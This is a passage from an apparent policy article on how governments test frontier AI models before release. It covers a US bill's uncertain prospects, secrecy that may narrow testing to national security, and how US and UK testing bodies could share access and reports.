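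The bill's chances are uncertain. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In November the Democrats won majorities in both houses, and Trahan may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. President Trump would presumably still have to sign the bill.

Secrecy also creates a risk that testers will neglect harms unrelated to national security. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a matter of national security, which overshadowed privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. A government centre staffed by weapons experts could easily spend all its time on weapons. A network could prevent this by reserving some of its testing days, perhaps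 a third, for harms such as bad medical advice or unfair decisions about benefits.

Rivalry between countries is the hardest of these problems for a network to solve, because the most advanced developers are concentrated in very few places. A country without its own developers can pass a law like the EU's that makes access a condition of selling there. This works best for products already on the market, where the developer has customers to lose. If the American government told a company to keep an unreleased model in the country, the company would probably delay its launch abroad instead of defying the order. Earlier in 2026, the administration blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals, according to NDTV Profit.

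Friendly governments could settle more of this in advance. If an American review takes three weeks and the company releases the model two days later, AISI has two days to test it. A written agreement could guarantee AISI at least ten working days before any release, or let British testers join the American review from the start. Hadfield and Clark suggest that governments recognise tests carried out in one another's countries. But a British minister could hardly rely on an American test whose results CAISI had not published, so the agreement would have to guarantee AISI the full report as well as access to the model.
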